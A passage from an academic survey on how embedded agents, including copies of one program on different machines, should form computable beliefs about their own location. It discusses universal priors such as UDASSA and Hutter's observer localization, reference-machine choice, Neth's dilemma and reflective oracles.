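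Repeating the same reasoning for more complicated sentences shows that the rule forces the agent to give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of arithmetical truths, so such a distribution is not even limit computable. Gaifman and Snir avoid this by requiring only that the probabilities of certain simple empirical sentences be definable. Mercier and colleagues object that those sentences contain hardly any arithmetic, which defeats the purpose of having a rich language.

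They then drop the rule for "there is". The agent must still give probability 1 to every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. When it can prove two sentences incompatible, the probability it gives to one or the other being true must still be the sum of their probabilities. This permits odd beliefs. For example, the agent might give probability 0.3 to there being a step at which machine 3 runs it, but probability 0 to there being such a step among the first *n*, for every *n*. Some of these distributions are limit computable. One can go through all the sentences in order, accepting each unless the axioms and the sentences already accepted refute it, and then average several such sets of accepted sentences that start from different empirical assumptions.

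None of these distributions is computable, however. Suppose a program computed one. A second program could then go through the sentences in order and accept either each sentence or its negation, always keeping the probability of everything accepted so far above zero. At least one choice must do this, and the program can find one by calculating both probabilities more and more precisely until one is clearly positive. The accepted sentences would form a consistent set that includes all the axioms and settles every question of arithmetic. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a set. No program can even approximate the probabilities from below, because the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. A lower bound on one therefore gives an upper bound on the other, which would make both computable.

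This does not by itself rule out computable beliefs about location. "Machine 3 is running me" is a different claim from "there is a step at which machine 3 runs me", since the second could be true while the agent is running on machine 7. In the Heating Up game, the agent needs a probability for the first claim. If late starts are discounted, it can compute that probability without settling the second. A defender can therefore meet the distribution requirement by limiting the agent's beliefs to pairs of a machine and a step, each of which a finite test can check.

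The restriction resembles the one that Mercier and colleagues criticize in Gaifman and Snir. It matters less here, because the agent wants to know where it is, and a list of pairs is enough for that. But an agent deciding whether to save power for a later copy of itself on machine 3 would need the probability that the copy will exist. As an alternative, Mercier and colleagues suggest not requiring the agent to know every theorem, only to be certain of *B* if it has learned both *A* and "*A* implies *B*". Logical induction relaxes the demand differently, by letting the prices become consistent over time.

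### Can a norm bind an agent that cannot follow it?

An opponent can accept these theorems but deny that they matter. They can hold that the agent in the engineer's example ought to have the true posterior, and that every agent simply falls short because no program can compute it. Lopez-Wild approaches the issue through a debate between Jennifer Carr and David Thorstad. Carr defends the study of ideally rational believers and accepts that its norms do not obey the principle that "ought" implies "can". She objects that theories designed for limited agents excuse some failings, such as a poor memory, but not others, such as a habit of relying on bad rules of thumb. She thinks that only convention separates the two.

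Thorstad answers that there is a principled way to draw the line. The standard depends on the fixed features of an agent's mind, such as the size of its working memory, and not on passing facts, such as what it is remembering now. He accepts that what is rational therefore varies from one agent to another. If two copies of a program run on machines with different amounts of memory, the right standard for each copy could also depend on its location.

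Lopez-Wild limits rational requirements to what a Turing machine can compute. This limit is the same for every agent, and more speed or memory would not change it. He argues that a rule no program can follow does not bind any real agent. He also objects that the ideal theory cannot distinguish a careful planner from someone who consults horoscopes, since it counts both as irrational. This objection seems too quick, because a standard that nobody can meet can still be used to rank those who fall short of it, as perfect play is in chess. But when the standard is an incomputable posterior, the agent may have no way to tell which of two guesses is closer to it.

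Even if "ought" implies "can", the distribution requirement does not follow from that principle alone. As Lopez-Wild notes, the principle implies only that the agent is not obliged to have incomputable beliefs, not that it is obliged to avoid them. To conclude that the agent's beliefs should form a computable distribution, he also needs the premise that they should be coherent. But Mercier and colleagues prove that no program can be coherent in the usual sense over a language that contains arithmetic, so by the same principle the agent would not be obliged to be coherent there. The argument for the distribution requirement is therefore strongest where the agent can meet it, as with pairs of machines and steps. For richer questions, a defender of "ought implies can" has to accept a weaker requirement, and logical induction is a natural candidate.

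## The case for a universal prior over locations

Someone who denies that "ought" implies "can" for beliefs may hold an agent to a standard that no program can meet. Solomonoff induction is such a standard for prediction, and several writers have extended it to beliefs about location. On this view, the right probabilities over located hypotheses come from a universal prior, and a real agent should approximate them as well as its time and memory allow. The same measure of simplicity is then used to compare both worlds and machines within a world.

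### A program for the world and a program for the location

The prior weights each located hypothesis by the lengths of two programs. The first, *q* bits long, computes the world. The second, *s* bits long, picks out a location in that world, perhaps by giving coordinates or finding a landmark and counting from there. The pair has weight 2^(−(*q*+*s*)), and if several pairs specify the same located hypothesis, their weights add. As data arrive, the agent discards every pair whose location receives different data and rescales the weights of the rest.

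The weights must add up to no more than 1. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits, so if every string were a program, the programs of each length would have a total weight of 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. The theory therefore uses only programs that mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a simple code of this kind for positive whole numbers. Each number is written in binary, with one zero in front for every digit after the first. Machines 1, 2, 3 and 4 have the codes 1, 010, 011 and 00100, so their weights are 1/2, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/32. The weights of all the positive whole numbers add up to exactly 1.

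Such a code penalizes large numbers much less than the prior 2^(−*i*) does. The code for machine 1,000,000 has 39 bits, so its weight is 2^(−39), compared with 2^(−1,000,000) under that prior. A universal computer can decode these strings with a program of fixed length, so the universal prior gives every machine at least a fixed fraction of the weight it has under this code. It gives some machines far more. For example, 2^1,000 has over a thousand bits in this code, but a short program can print it.

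### UDASSA and observer localization

According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed this approach on a mailing list called everything-list. The name stands for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". The universal distribution is Solomonoff's prior applied to single patterns of information. The absolute self-selection assumption adapts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea that you should think of yourself as a random pick from all observers. In Dai's version, the pick is from observer-moments, slices of experience too short to contain any perceptible change. For a program, an observer-moment corresponds roughly to a machine and a step.

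Hal Finney set out the theory in *Summary of UDASSA*. He called a pattern's probability under the universal distribution its "measure". Under the theory, an observer should expect to be a pattern with high measure. Finney suspected that most of the measure of observers like us comes from two-part programs, in which one part creates a universe and the other selects an observer from it. Each part can be short, whereas a program that produced the observer directly would have to contain every detail of the observer.

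Finney admitted that his rule seems to suggest that you might be a table, or the number 3, which is a very simple pattern. He responded by comparing only patterns similar to us in nature and complexity. He also assumed that nothing exists except information. An agent can use the weights without accepting this, since they also apply to two metal machines in a house.

Paul Christiano reached the same idea in April 2011, apparently independently, and said so when Dai pointed out the resemblance. In a passage that *UDASSA* quotes, he applies the complexity prior directly to experiences, whereas the usual practice is to choose a universe by its complexity and then use a different rule to decide who in it one might be. In a world with infinitely many copies of the agent, probability cannot be divided evenly among them, but a complexity prior can give every copy a positive weight and still have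 a finite total.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, reached a similar proposal from physics. Cosmology has moved from an Earth-centred world to a sun-centred one and then to theories of many universes, with each step enlarging the postulated world. Hutter argues that beyond some point this progress reverses, because a theory in which nearly everything exists somewhere predicts nothing. He therefore adds a description of where the observer is. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) gives the resulting rule, which is to choose the theory with the smallest total length of the world's description and the "observer localization".

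Suppose a theory claims that every possible record of a million bits exists somewhere. A program of perhaps 50 bits could list them all, but specifying which record is yours would generally take another million bits. A theory with 5,000 bits of laws and a 300-bit address is much shorter overall. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point about Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. Directions to a particular book would be about as long as its text, unless the librarians had put it somewhere easy to describe.

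Hutter's rule selects the single shortest description, while Dai and Finney add up all the descriptions that fit. When many machines fit the agent's data, the two methods can favour different worlds.

### Two worlds with different numbers of machines

Suppose world A has a program of *a* bits and contains 2^20 machines, about a million, each with a 20-bit address. World B's program is 10 bits longer, but B contains only 2^5 = 32 machines, each with a 5-bit address. Each machine in A then has weight 2^(−(*a*+20)), and each machine in B has weight 2^(−(*a*+15)).

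If the agent's observations fit exactly one machine in each world, the odds favour B by 2^5, or 32 to 1, because world A is 10 bits simpler but finding the agent in it takes 15 more bits. If the observations fit every machine, the million weights in A add up to 2^(−*a*) and the 32 weights in B add up to 2^(−(*a*+10)), so the odds favour A by 1,024 to 1. Hutter's rule would choose B in both cases, because it depends only on the shortest complete description.

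The two ways of updating from the Sleeping Beauty problem again give different odds. Suppose both start with A 1,024 times as probable as B.

| Rule | Observations fit one machine in each world | Observations fit every machine |
|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 32 to 1 for B | 1,024 to 1 for A |
| Update worlds, then divide among locations | 1,024 to 1 for A | 1,024 to 1 for A |
| Count every matching machine equally | 1,024 to 1 for A | about 34 million to 1 for A |

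With addresses of equal length, the universal prior works like drawing a machine at random from each world. World A becomes less probable when only one in a million of its machines fits, but it doesn't become more probable merely because it contains many machines. Suppose the agent is playing the Heating Up game and only B's machines have fans. The probability *p* that its machine stays cool is 32/33 in the first case, so it should try for all ten prizes, and 1/1,025 in the second, so it should take the single prize.

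Addresses can differ in length, and the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem depends on their lengths. As *UDASSA* explains, if the three possible wakings have equally long descriptions, each gets 1/3. But if one bit gives the result of the coin toss, and a second bit, needed only after tails, identifies the waking, then heads has weight 1/2 and the two tails wakings have 1/4 each. The universal prior can therefore give either of the answers that philosophers defend, depending on which programs are shortest.

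### What the prior gains

The main attraction is that the universal prior dominates every computable distribution over located hypotheses, which no computable prior can do.

To see how large a fraction dominance guarantees, suppose a 100-bit program computes a distribution that gives some machine a probability of 1/1,000. A code based on this distribution can identify the machine in about 10 bits, so the machine has a description of about 110 bits. The universal prior therefore gives it a weight of at least about 2^(−110), which is roughly 2^(−100) times its probability under the distribution.

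The universal prior protects the agent from the engineer, who could inflict an infinite average loss on an agent using any computable prior he knew. If he chooses machines by a 100-bit program, an agent using the universal prior loses at most about 100 bits on average. To inflict a larger loss, he would need a longer program or a method that no program can carry out.

The two-part prior also helps with the problem of what counts as running a program. If a clock matches the agent's states only by means of a table, the program that picks out the location must include the table, which makes it longer. The shortest description of the table is usually a copy of the agent's program and inputs. If those take 10,000 bits, the program for the clock must include all of them, while the program for the attic machine needs only the machine's address and a short translation of its instructions. Poor candidates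 get very little weight, so no one has to decide exactly where running a program stops and mere resemblance begins.

*UDASSA* applies this reasoning to a thought experiment about encryption. A computer runs an encrypted simulation of a brain, and the only key is in another galaxy. To anyone without the key, the computer seems to be shuffling random strings. A location program can still use the key to read the simulation, but it needs a few more bits to specify where the key is. If somebody destroys the key, the program can fetch it from an earlier step of the world's history. No such key ever existed for a brick wall, so a location program that reads a mind from the wall would have to contain the whole mind.

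### What it costs to compute

The result Leike and Hutter proved about Solomonoff's M also holds for locations. The universal prior is lower semicomputable, but the probability of one location given the data is only limit computable, so the agent's estimate of it can go up or down.

For example, suppose that after a day's computing the agent has found only one description that fits, which is 30 bits long and leads to the cellar. The agent therefore gives the cellar probability 1. On the ninth day, it finds a 25-bit description that leads to the attic, and the cellar's probability falls to 1/33. Next year it may find a 20-bit description that leads to the cellar. No program can rule out such a discovery in every case, because some short programs take an extremely long time to produce anything.

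Some repairs to M make it harder to compute. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes that the probability M loses to programs that stop printing leaves an agent open to a Dutch Book. Normalizing M fixes this, but Leike and Hutter prove that the normalized prior is only limit computable and can no longer be approximated from below. They also show that another repair, excluding every program that eventually stops printing, yields a prior that is not even limit computable for at least one universal computer.

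Finney accepted that the measure is incomputable but thought that being able to approximate it was good enough. The quality of the approximation depends on how long one waits. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a method that gives each opening string of *n* program bits a fraction 2^(−*n*) of the computer's time. A 20-bit program then runs about a million times more slowly than it would alone, so the method soon benefits from programs that are both short and fast. But to come reliably close to the exact values, the agent must also wait for the slowest programs of each length, and that wait grows faster than any computable function.

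### Which universal computer?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Neth gives the example of predicting the next bit after a row of zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than a program that prints ten zeros and then only ones. But the second program is shorter on some "gruesome" universal computers, and a Solomonoff predictor based on such a computer may predict a one next.

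The choice of universal computer can make a location simple in the same way. On one computer, a 1-bit program might pick out the cellar and a 10-bit program the attic, while on another the lengths are reversed. If these are the only descriptions that matter, the cellar is 512 times as probable as the attic on the first computer, and the ratio is reversed on the second. With a fan only in the cellar, *p* is 512/513 for an agent using the first computer and 1/513 for an agent using the second, although both use a universal prior and agree about every fact.

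The standard reply is that the choice of computer matters less as data accumulate. Any universal computer can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so the priors defined by the two computers dominate each other. A convergence theorem then implies that their predictions converge, except on data streams that have probability zero under both. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) says that the choice therefore matters only for short sequences, and recommends putting prior knowledge in front of the data to make the sequence longer. In the extreme case, the agent would start with all scientific knowledge.

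This is a reasonable answer for prediction, but it fails for the two machines. The cellar and attic copies receive the same data, so each observation leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. After a century of identical inputs, one agent would still favour the cellar by 512 to 1, and the other the attic by the same margin. Adding all of science to the beginning of the data would not help, since both copies would receive it.

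The alternative is to justify choosing a particular computer as the reference. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls the formal identification of natural universal machines the most important open problem in the field and probably the hardest. It suggests listing the properties a natural machine should have and proving that some machine has them all. Even with such a proof, we would still have to choose between machines if two of them had all the properties but gave the attic different probabilities as our location.

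### Neth's dilemma

Neth grants that Solomonoff priors converge and that computable approximations to them exist, but argues that advocates cannot rely on both facts at once. The convergence theorem applies to the incomputable priors, while different computable approximations do not always converge.

For example, suppose two engineers build cut-down versions of Solomonoff's predictor. The first lets each candidate program use *n*² steps to produce the *n*th bit, and the second allows *n*⁴. If the true sequence takes about *n*³ steps per bit and has no faster description, the second predictor can learn it, but the first may never do so. More data will not make their predictions agree, because the first never gives the right program enough time. The choice of time limit therefore creates the kind of lasting disagreement that convergence was supposed to remove.

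Neth concludes that advocates must give up either universal convergence or a prior that programs can use. The exact prior converges, but no program can use it to guide inferences. Approximations lose universal convergence, and the choice of language becomes a lasting source of subjectivity again. An advocate who wants a standard of rational prediction could answer that an ideal can be correct without being usable, but this gives up the hope that the standard would also tell a working agent what to believe.

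The dilemma is more damaging for beliefs about location. Even if an agent could compute the exact prior, its beliefs about its location might not converge, because convergence requires data that distinguish the candidates. Someone who defends the universal prior as the ideal for these beliefs must therefore argue for a particular reference computer, and cannot rely on data to make the choice unimportant.

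Ebtekar and colleagues, who list Neth among the critics of universal induction, offer such an argument. They drop the search for an absolute notion of simplicity and measure program lengths from the agent's "information vantage point". Their reference computer has an extra tape holding all the information the agent already has, including any programming languages it knows, and a short program can look things up there. Someone who has memorized *Hamlet* can produce the text from the title alone, while someone who has never seen the play needs the whole script, perhaps compressed.

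Their main theorem limits how much a rival predictor can beat the universal one from this vantage point. On any finite string of data, the rival's advantage is at most the amount of information about the data that its code contains and the agent's tape lacks, plus a constant. They also prove that no short program can reliably create such information, so an agent cannot design a much better predictor from what it knows. The bound holds for each string separately, so it does not depend on convergence. It also covers a rival that computes for a fixed time and then stops, with an extra allowance for the bits needed to describe that time.

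This is a good reply to the complaint that the choice of language is arbitrary in prediction, but it helps less with whether a copy is in the cellar or the attic. If both machines store the same information, both copies have the same vantage point and will assign the same weights, so they at least won't disagree. But the bound measures success at predicting data, and neither copy's data include its location. A tape that makes the cellar easy to describe could therefore support predictions as good as those from a tape that makes the attic easy to describe.

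The theorem is also limited to the logarithmic score. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that it fails when a predictor must guess 0 or 1 and is penalized for each mistake. There is a sequence on which a universal predictor is wrong every time, although one of two simple strategies, always guessing 0 or always guessing 1, would be right at least half the time. They think such a sequence is unlikely to arise naturally. Still, an agent in the Heating Up game has to choose an action, so the theorem's guarantee does not directly apply to it.

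### Landmarks and thick wires

Even if everyone agrees on a reference computer, the universal prior will usually treat some copies of the agent as more probable than others merely because they are easier to describe. *UDASSA* considers two people on Earth whose observer-moments share the same laws of physics. If the first is nearer to some natural starting point for coordinates and takes *k* fewer bits to locate, that person's moment has 2^*k* times the measure of the other's. A giant arrow pointing at someone could also increase that person's measure. A person walking across a park might gain or lose measure without feeling any different.

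Betting makes the oddity clearer. With the whole-number code described earlier, machine 1 has weight 1/2 and machine 2 has weight 1/8. If the same program runs on both, each copy gives probability 4/5 to being on machine 1. A bookmaker offers each copy a bet that wins £1 on machine 1 and loses £2 on machine 2. Each copy expects to gain 0.8 × £1 − 0.2 × £2 = £0.40, so it accepts. The copy on machine 1 wins £1 and the copy on machine 2 loses £2, so together they lose £1 each time the bookmaker makes the offer.

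It is hard to see why the length of a machine's number should be evidence about whether one is running on it. A defender can say that the copy on machine 1 has done well, and that a self-interested agent has no reason to care about the pair. But the copy on machine 2 used the same reasoning, and its position was worse only because its machine had a longer number.

The better defence is that some bias is unavoidable with infinitely many machines, and that dominance limits this one. Large bonuses are also rare, because the weights within a world add up to at most 1, so no more than 1,024 machines can have a weight of 2^(−10) or above. In world A, that is about one machine in a thousand, so most of the million have weights much closer to 2^(−20). This defence is strong for large worlds, but it gives no reason to weight two machines unevenly when they are the only ones.

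Some defenders count the prior's bias toward thicker computers as an advantage. They imagine an engineer slicing a computer whose parts are two atoms thick into two computers, each one atom thick, that both keep running the same program. Anyone who counts computers must specify when during the slicing one computer becomes two. If location programs work by pointing at atoms, that moment doesn't matter, because each layer of the thick computer already had its own description and the total weight is the same before and after.

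A computer twice as thick therefore gets twice the weight. If the cellar machine is two atoms thick and the attic machine is one atom thick, the program should assign probability 2/3 to being in the cellar, although its computation doesn't depend on thickness. An agent that valued its future in proportion to this weight would be indifferent between moving to a machine half as thick and taking a 50% chance of being shut down, though few people would consider these equally bad.

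Whether the prior favours thick computers depends on how the shortest location programs work. A program might find the computer once, at an early step, and then follow it by recognizing its computation. Shaving a layer off the computer would hardly lengthen such a program, so thickness would make almost no difference. Slicing the computer into two working halves would still matter, because the program would need another bit to specify which half to follow. The advocates have assumed the necessary fact about program lengths but have not proved it.

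### Guessing at an ideal

Much of the theory's appeal rests on similar assumptions. Finney only suspected that the shortest programs for an observer's experience divide into a world and a location. A shorter program might mix the two, for example by reusing the code for the world as an address. Requiring the two-part form by definition avoids this, but then the prior no longer follows just from applying Solomonoff's method to the agent's data.

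Even with the division in place, the shortest location program could work in many different ways. If ten copies of the agent sit in a row of numbered rooms, a program might count from the left or from the right, look for the largest room, or find the room nearest to a famous building. These methods can favour different copies. A program might also draw a copy at random from all those in the world, which would make the agent's beliefs depend on how many copies there are. No general procedure finds the shortest program for a given output, so the agent can't just check which method the shortest program uses.

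This weakens the comparison with other ideals that people only approximate. A doctor who estimates the odds of an illness from its frequency and a test result is doing a small version of the full Bayesian calculation, and the small version is useful because it resembles the full one. An agent guessing whether the cellar has a shorter description than the attic has no such small version to use. One can therefore think Solomonoff induction is a good model of ideal prediction and still doubt that it helps much with location.

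The agent could treat the universal prior itself as uncertain. Suppose it knows that one of the two machines has a description 3 bits shorter than the other, but not which one. The exact prior gives the cellar either 8/9 or 1/9, and an agent that considers these equally likely arrives at (8/9 + 1/9)/2 = 1/2. This is a sensible answer, but the agent could have divided its belief evenly without any theory of program length. With infinitely many machines, it can't divide its belief evenly and has to choose a rate at which to discount longer addresses. Dominance implies that the ideal prior would do nearly as well as any computable choice, but not which choice comes closest to the ideal.

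## The case for computability relative to a reflective oracle

Solomonoff's predictor cannot appear in the worlds it considers, because no ordinary program computes its predictions. An agent with a computable prior can appear in a computable world, but it may never learn that world if another machine runs its program and does the opposite of what it predicts. In both cases, the agent's hypotheses do not match the machines that make up its world. A third view is that the agent's beliefs should be computable by the same kind of machine that makes up the world, so that the agent and any copies of it can appear in its own hypotheses.

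Giving every machine more power is not enough to achieve this. If all machines can consult a device that correctly reports whether any ordinary program halts, they can compute Solomonoff's predictions. But the agent must then consider worlds built from these stronger machines, and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* points out that the machines in those worlds cannot compute the best predictor for them. The same problem arises with any device that always gives definite answers, however powerful. A reflective oracle avoids it by sometimes answering at random.

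### Querying the oracle

A query to a reflective oracle consists of a program T that can flip coins, a history *x* for T to read, and a threshold *p* between 0 and 1. The oracle must answer 1 if the probability that T prints 1, given *x*, is above *p*, and 0 if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random. The oracle is called "reflective" because T may consult the same oracle while running.

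Suppose T prints 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. A machine can estimate this probability by querying the oracle, which returns 0 for the threshold 1/2, then 1 for 1/4, then 0 for 3/8. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten queries narrow it to a width of 1/1,024. The machine never has to run T, which matters when two programs try to predict each other, because if each ran the other, neither would finish.

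Some programs may run forever without printing anything. If T prints 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, it runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle then answers as if T printed 1 with some probability *q* between 0.3 and 0.5, dividing the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. This turns every program's output into a proper probability distribution, but the definition does not specify how the missing probability is divided.

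The clearest example of why the oracle needs random answers is a program L that queries it about L's own output. L obtains its own source code by quining and queries the oracle on whether L prints 1 with a probability greater than 1/2. It then prints 0 if the answer is 1, and 1 if the answer is 0. Let *r* be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that L prints 1 with probability 1 − *r*. If 1 − *r* were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer 1, and L would never print 1. If 1 − *r* were below 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer 0, and L would always print 1. Both cases are contradictory, so *r* must be 1/2, and L prints each digit half the time.

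### From an existence proof to a search

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced the device so that agents in game theory could treat other agents as an ordinary part of the world. A standard description of a game lists its players separately from everything else, although real players are physical objects like rocks and clouds. The paper's test case is Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs and each can predict the other perfectly, no pair of choices is consistent.

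With the oracle, an agent can choose between two actions by a single query. It writes a program E that prints 1 with probability

(*u*(1) − *u*(0) + 1)/2,

where *u*(1) and *u*(0) are the expected utilities of the two actions on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks whether that probability exceeds 1/2. In the Heating Up game, let ten prizes have a utility of 1 and one prize a utility of 0.1. If the agent gives probability 0.5 to its machine staying cool, E prints 1 with probability (0.5 − 0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.7, the oracle answers 1, and the agent tries for all ten. If *p* is exactly 0.1, the probability is 1/2 and the oracle may answer either way, but both actions are then equally good. An ordinary program that waited for ever more precise estimates to separate two equal values would wait forever.

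Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents choosing this way play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, each player chooses heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle. The original queries contained a program and a threshold but no history. A fixed-point theorem shows that a reflective oracle exists but gives no method for building one.

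*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) adds the history and describes a search that builds an oracle in the limit. The search lists all possible queries. At stage *k*, it guesses the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each of the first *k* queries, in multiples of 2^(−*k*). It tests the guesses by running the programs in those queries for *k* steps. For example, if a program has already printed 1 with a total probability above the query's threshold, the guess for that query must be 1. When a set of guesses passes, the search moves on to *k* + 1 queries and refines the earlier guesses. When no refinement passes, it goes back and tries other guesses.

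Each stage has only finitely many possible guesses, so the search eventually stops going back to any given stage, and its guesses converge to a reflective oracle. The oracle is therefore limit computable. Leike and colleagues add that no reflective oracle is computable. If one were, a program like L could calculate the oracle's answer about the program and do the opposite with certainty, so no answer would be consistent.

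### An agent among its own hypotheses

The construction lets a prior contain a grain of truth even when the world includes other agents that use the same kind of prior. Earlier solutions covered only small examples. In one example, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and they consider only policies that cooperate until some fixed round or until the other player defects, then defect forever. The best response to any mixture of these policies is also a policy of this kind. But if the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may not be among the policies they consider.

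Leike and colleagues take as hypotheses all the worlds that a machine with a given reflective oracle can generate, after the oracle has divided up any missing probability. This reflective class contains every computable world, a Bayesian mixture that dominates the whole class, and an optimal policy for an agent that uses this mixture. Reflective AIXI, a version of AIXI with these hypotheses, can therefore consider worlds that contain other agents like itself. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor stated in 2015 that a machine with the oracle could compute the optimal policies, and Leike and colleagues later proved it.

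The same property changes the case of the attic machine, which controls a lamp by doing the opposite of what the agent predicts. Suppose both machines have the same reflective oracle, and the attic machine queries it on whether the agent's probability for "on" exceeds 1/2. If that probability is 0.4, the lamp is certain to turn on, so the agent's forecast is wrong by 0.6. Any forecast other than 1/2 is wrong by more than 1/2. But the lamp's behaviour is now among the agent's hypotheses, so dominance ensures that, with probability 1, the agent makes only finitely many errors of that size. From some point on, its forecast must be exactly 1/2, which is correct because the oracle's random answers make the lamp behave like a fair coin.

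A grain of truth does not by itself make an agent act well in an unknown world. Leike and colleagues describe two players in repeated Matching Pennies who do not know what game they are playing. One keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads and wins only a third of the time. The losing player could do better, but it never tries another strategy because, under its sufficiently dogmatic prior, any change would probably mean no reward ever again. Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that players using this method approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable game, even if they do not know the game at first.

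Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, complete the case where the players know the game. They say the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They prove that Bayesian players who spread their beliefs over the reflective class approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable game that repeats forever. They also extend the oracle to programs that print more than two symbols.

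Earlier impossibility theorems had suggested that no large class of policies could support such a result. One of these theorems assumes that for every randomizing policy in the class, some deterministic policy always picks an action that the randomizing policy had a reasonable chance of picking. The reflective class violates this assumption because it contains a policy that at step *t* uses the oracle to determine what policy number *t* on a list will do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so each one at some step picks an action that this policy had no chance of picking.

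### Predicting one's own actions

AIXI plans its future actions, so it does not need to predict them. Meulemans and colleagues study Bayesian agents that predict both their percepts and their own actions. Each hypothesis is a "universe" that describes how the agent and its surroundings develop together. An agent's choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will choose.

They illustrate this with the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each copy 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent assigns probability *m* to its copy making the same choice, the expected value of cooperating is 3*m* and that of defecting is *m* + 4(1 − *m*) = 4 − 3*m*, so the agent should cooperate if *m* exceeds 2/3. An agent that treats the two choices as independent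 will always defect, because defecting gives it 1 more whatever the copy does.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agents' priors contain a grain of truth, their play approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is then nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are linked to those of others. Those beliefs need not match the true links, and the paper defines a separate equilibrium based on the true ones. It also proves that under a Solomonoff prior over universes, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. A universe with similar agents has a shorter description than one with dissimilar agents, so it gets more weight. The paper uses reflective oracles to construct priors that cover all computable universes and still contain the grain of truth.

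*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) proposes a closely related agent, self-reflective AIXI. Like joint AIXI, it predicts the joint history of its actions and percepts, but its hypotheses are machines with a reflective oracle. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected reward, conditional on taking that action. It predicts its later actions instead of assuming that it will control them. The oracle ensures that the agent's hypotheses include its own behaviour, which joint AIXI's hypotheses did not.

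Radiation in some rooms of a nuclear site might flip bits in a cleanup robot's memory and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep entering those rooms, planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions has an advantage here, because it can learn that it behaves badly in those rooms and stay out. Wyeth suggests changing the Heating Up game in the same way, so that the heat corrupts the agent's decisions. He thinks the original version is a poor objection to AIXI, because an approximation of AIXI with experience of similar situations could learn to predict that it would heat up.

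Uncertainty about its own future actions can also make an agent act worse. In another of Wyeth's examples, an agent wants to reach a nearby island and can easily swim there, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. If it doubts that it will choose to swim, it may never jump in. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in its own future choices would act almost optimally. He later added a note that the proof fails because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it does not take, and that he doubts the theorem is true as stated. So even when nothing interferes with its actions, self-reflective AIXI has not been proved to plan well.

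### Learning part of a pattern

An embedded agent may understand only part of what it observes. It might know how its camera copies an image but have no model of what will pass in front of the lens. Solomonoff's M can fail to learn a rule that covers only part of the data, even one as simple as each even bit repeating the odd bit before it. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* proves that the mixture over the reflective class learns every computable rule of this kind, whatever produces the other bits.

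The proof compares the mixture with a hypothesis that follows the rule on the even bits and copies the mixture's forecasts on the odd bits. A machine with the oracle can compute those forecasts, so the hypothesis is in the reflective class and the mixture dominates it. Since the two agree on every odd bit, the hypothesis can gain an advantage only on the even bits, and dominance limits its total advantage. The same argument does not work for M, because no hypothesis in M's class can compute M's forecasts.

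The result also covers rules that give only a range, such as "the next bit is 1 with probability between 0.4 and 0.6". Let *d* be the distance between a forecast and the range the rule allows. If the data obey the rule, the expected sum of *d*² over all time is at most

(*K* + *C*) · ln 2 / 2,

where *K* is the length in bits of the rule's description and *C* is a constant. If *K* + *C* is 100, the sum is at most about 35. On average, then, the forecast will be more than 0.1 outside the range no more than about 3,500 times in an infinite future.

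The mixture is also calibrated on every sequence, without even a probability-zero set of exceptions. If its forecasts keep falling well inside the range from 0.69 to 0.71, the proportion of 1s among the bits with forecasts in that range will get arbitrarily close to the range, provided that forecasts near the edges count for less.

### Which of two identical machines

When the agents know the game, the designer tells each one where it is. Fallenstein and colleagues describe the world as a program with a numbered slot for each agent's action. Agent *i*, whose code includes the number *i*, evaluates an action by working out what would happen if that action filled slot *i*. In the known games that Wyeth and colleagues study, a player's beliefs about the environment also depend on the player's index. If slot 1 belongs to the cellar machine and an engineer installs agent 1's code in the attic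 as well, the attic copy will also treat slot 1 as its own, because its code includes no other possibility.

When the agents do not know the game, their hypotheses are probability distributions over histories. Suppose two programs simulate the whole house, one printing the history of the cellar machine and the other the history of the attic machine. These programs correspond to two located hypotheses. But if both machines always receive the same inputs, the programs print the same history and define the same distribution. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* assigns weights to distributions, so the two programs count as one hypothesis and the agent's beliefs do not distinguish the cellar from the attic.

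If a designer instead gave each program its own weight and treated the two weights as the agent's beliefs about its location, the ratio of those weights would depend forever on which program was shorter, as it does with the universal prior.

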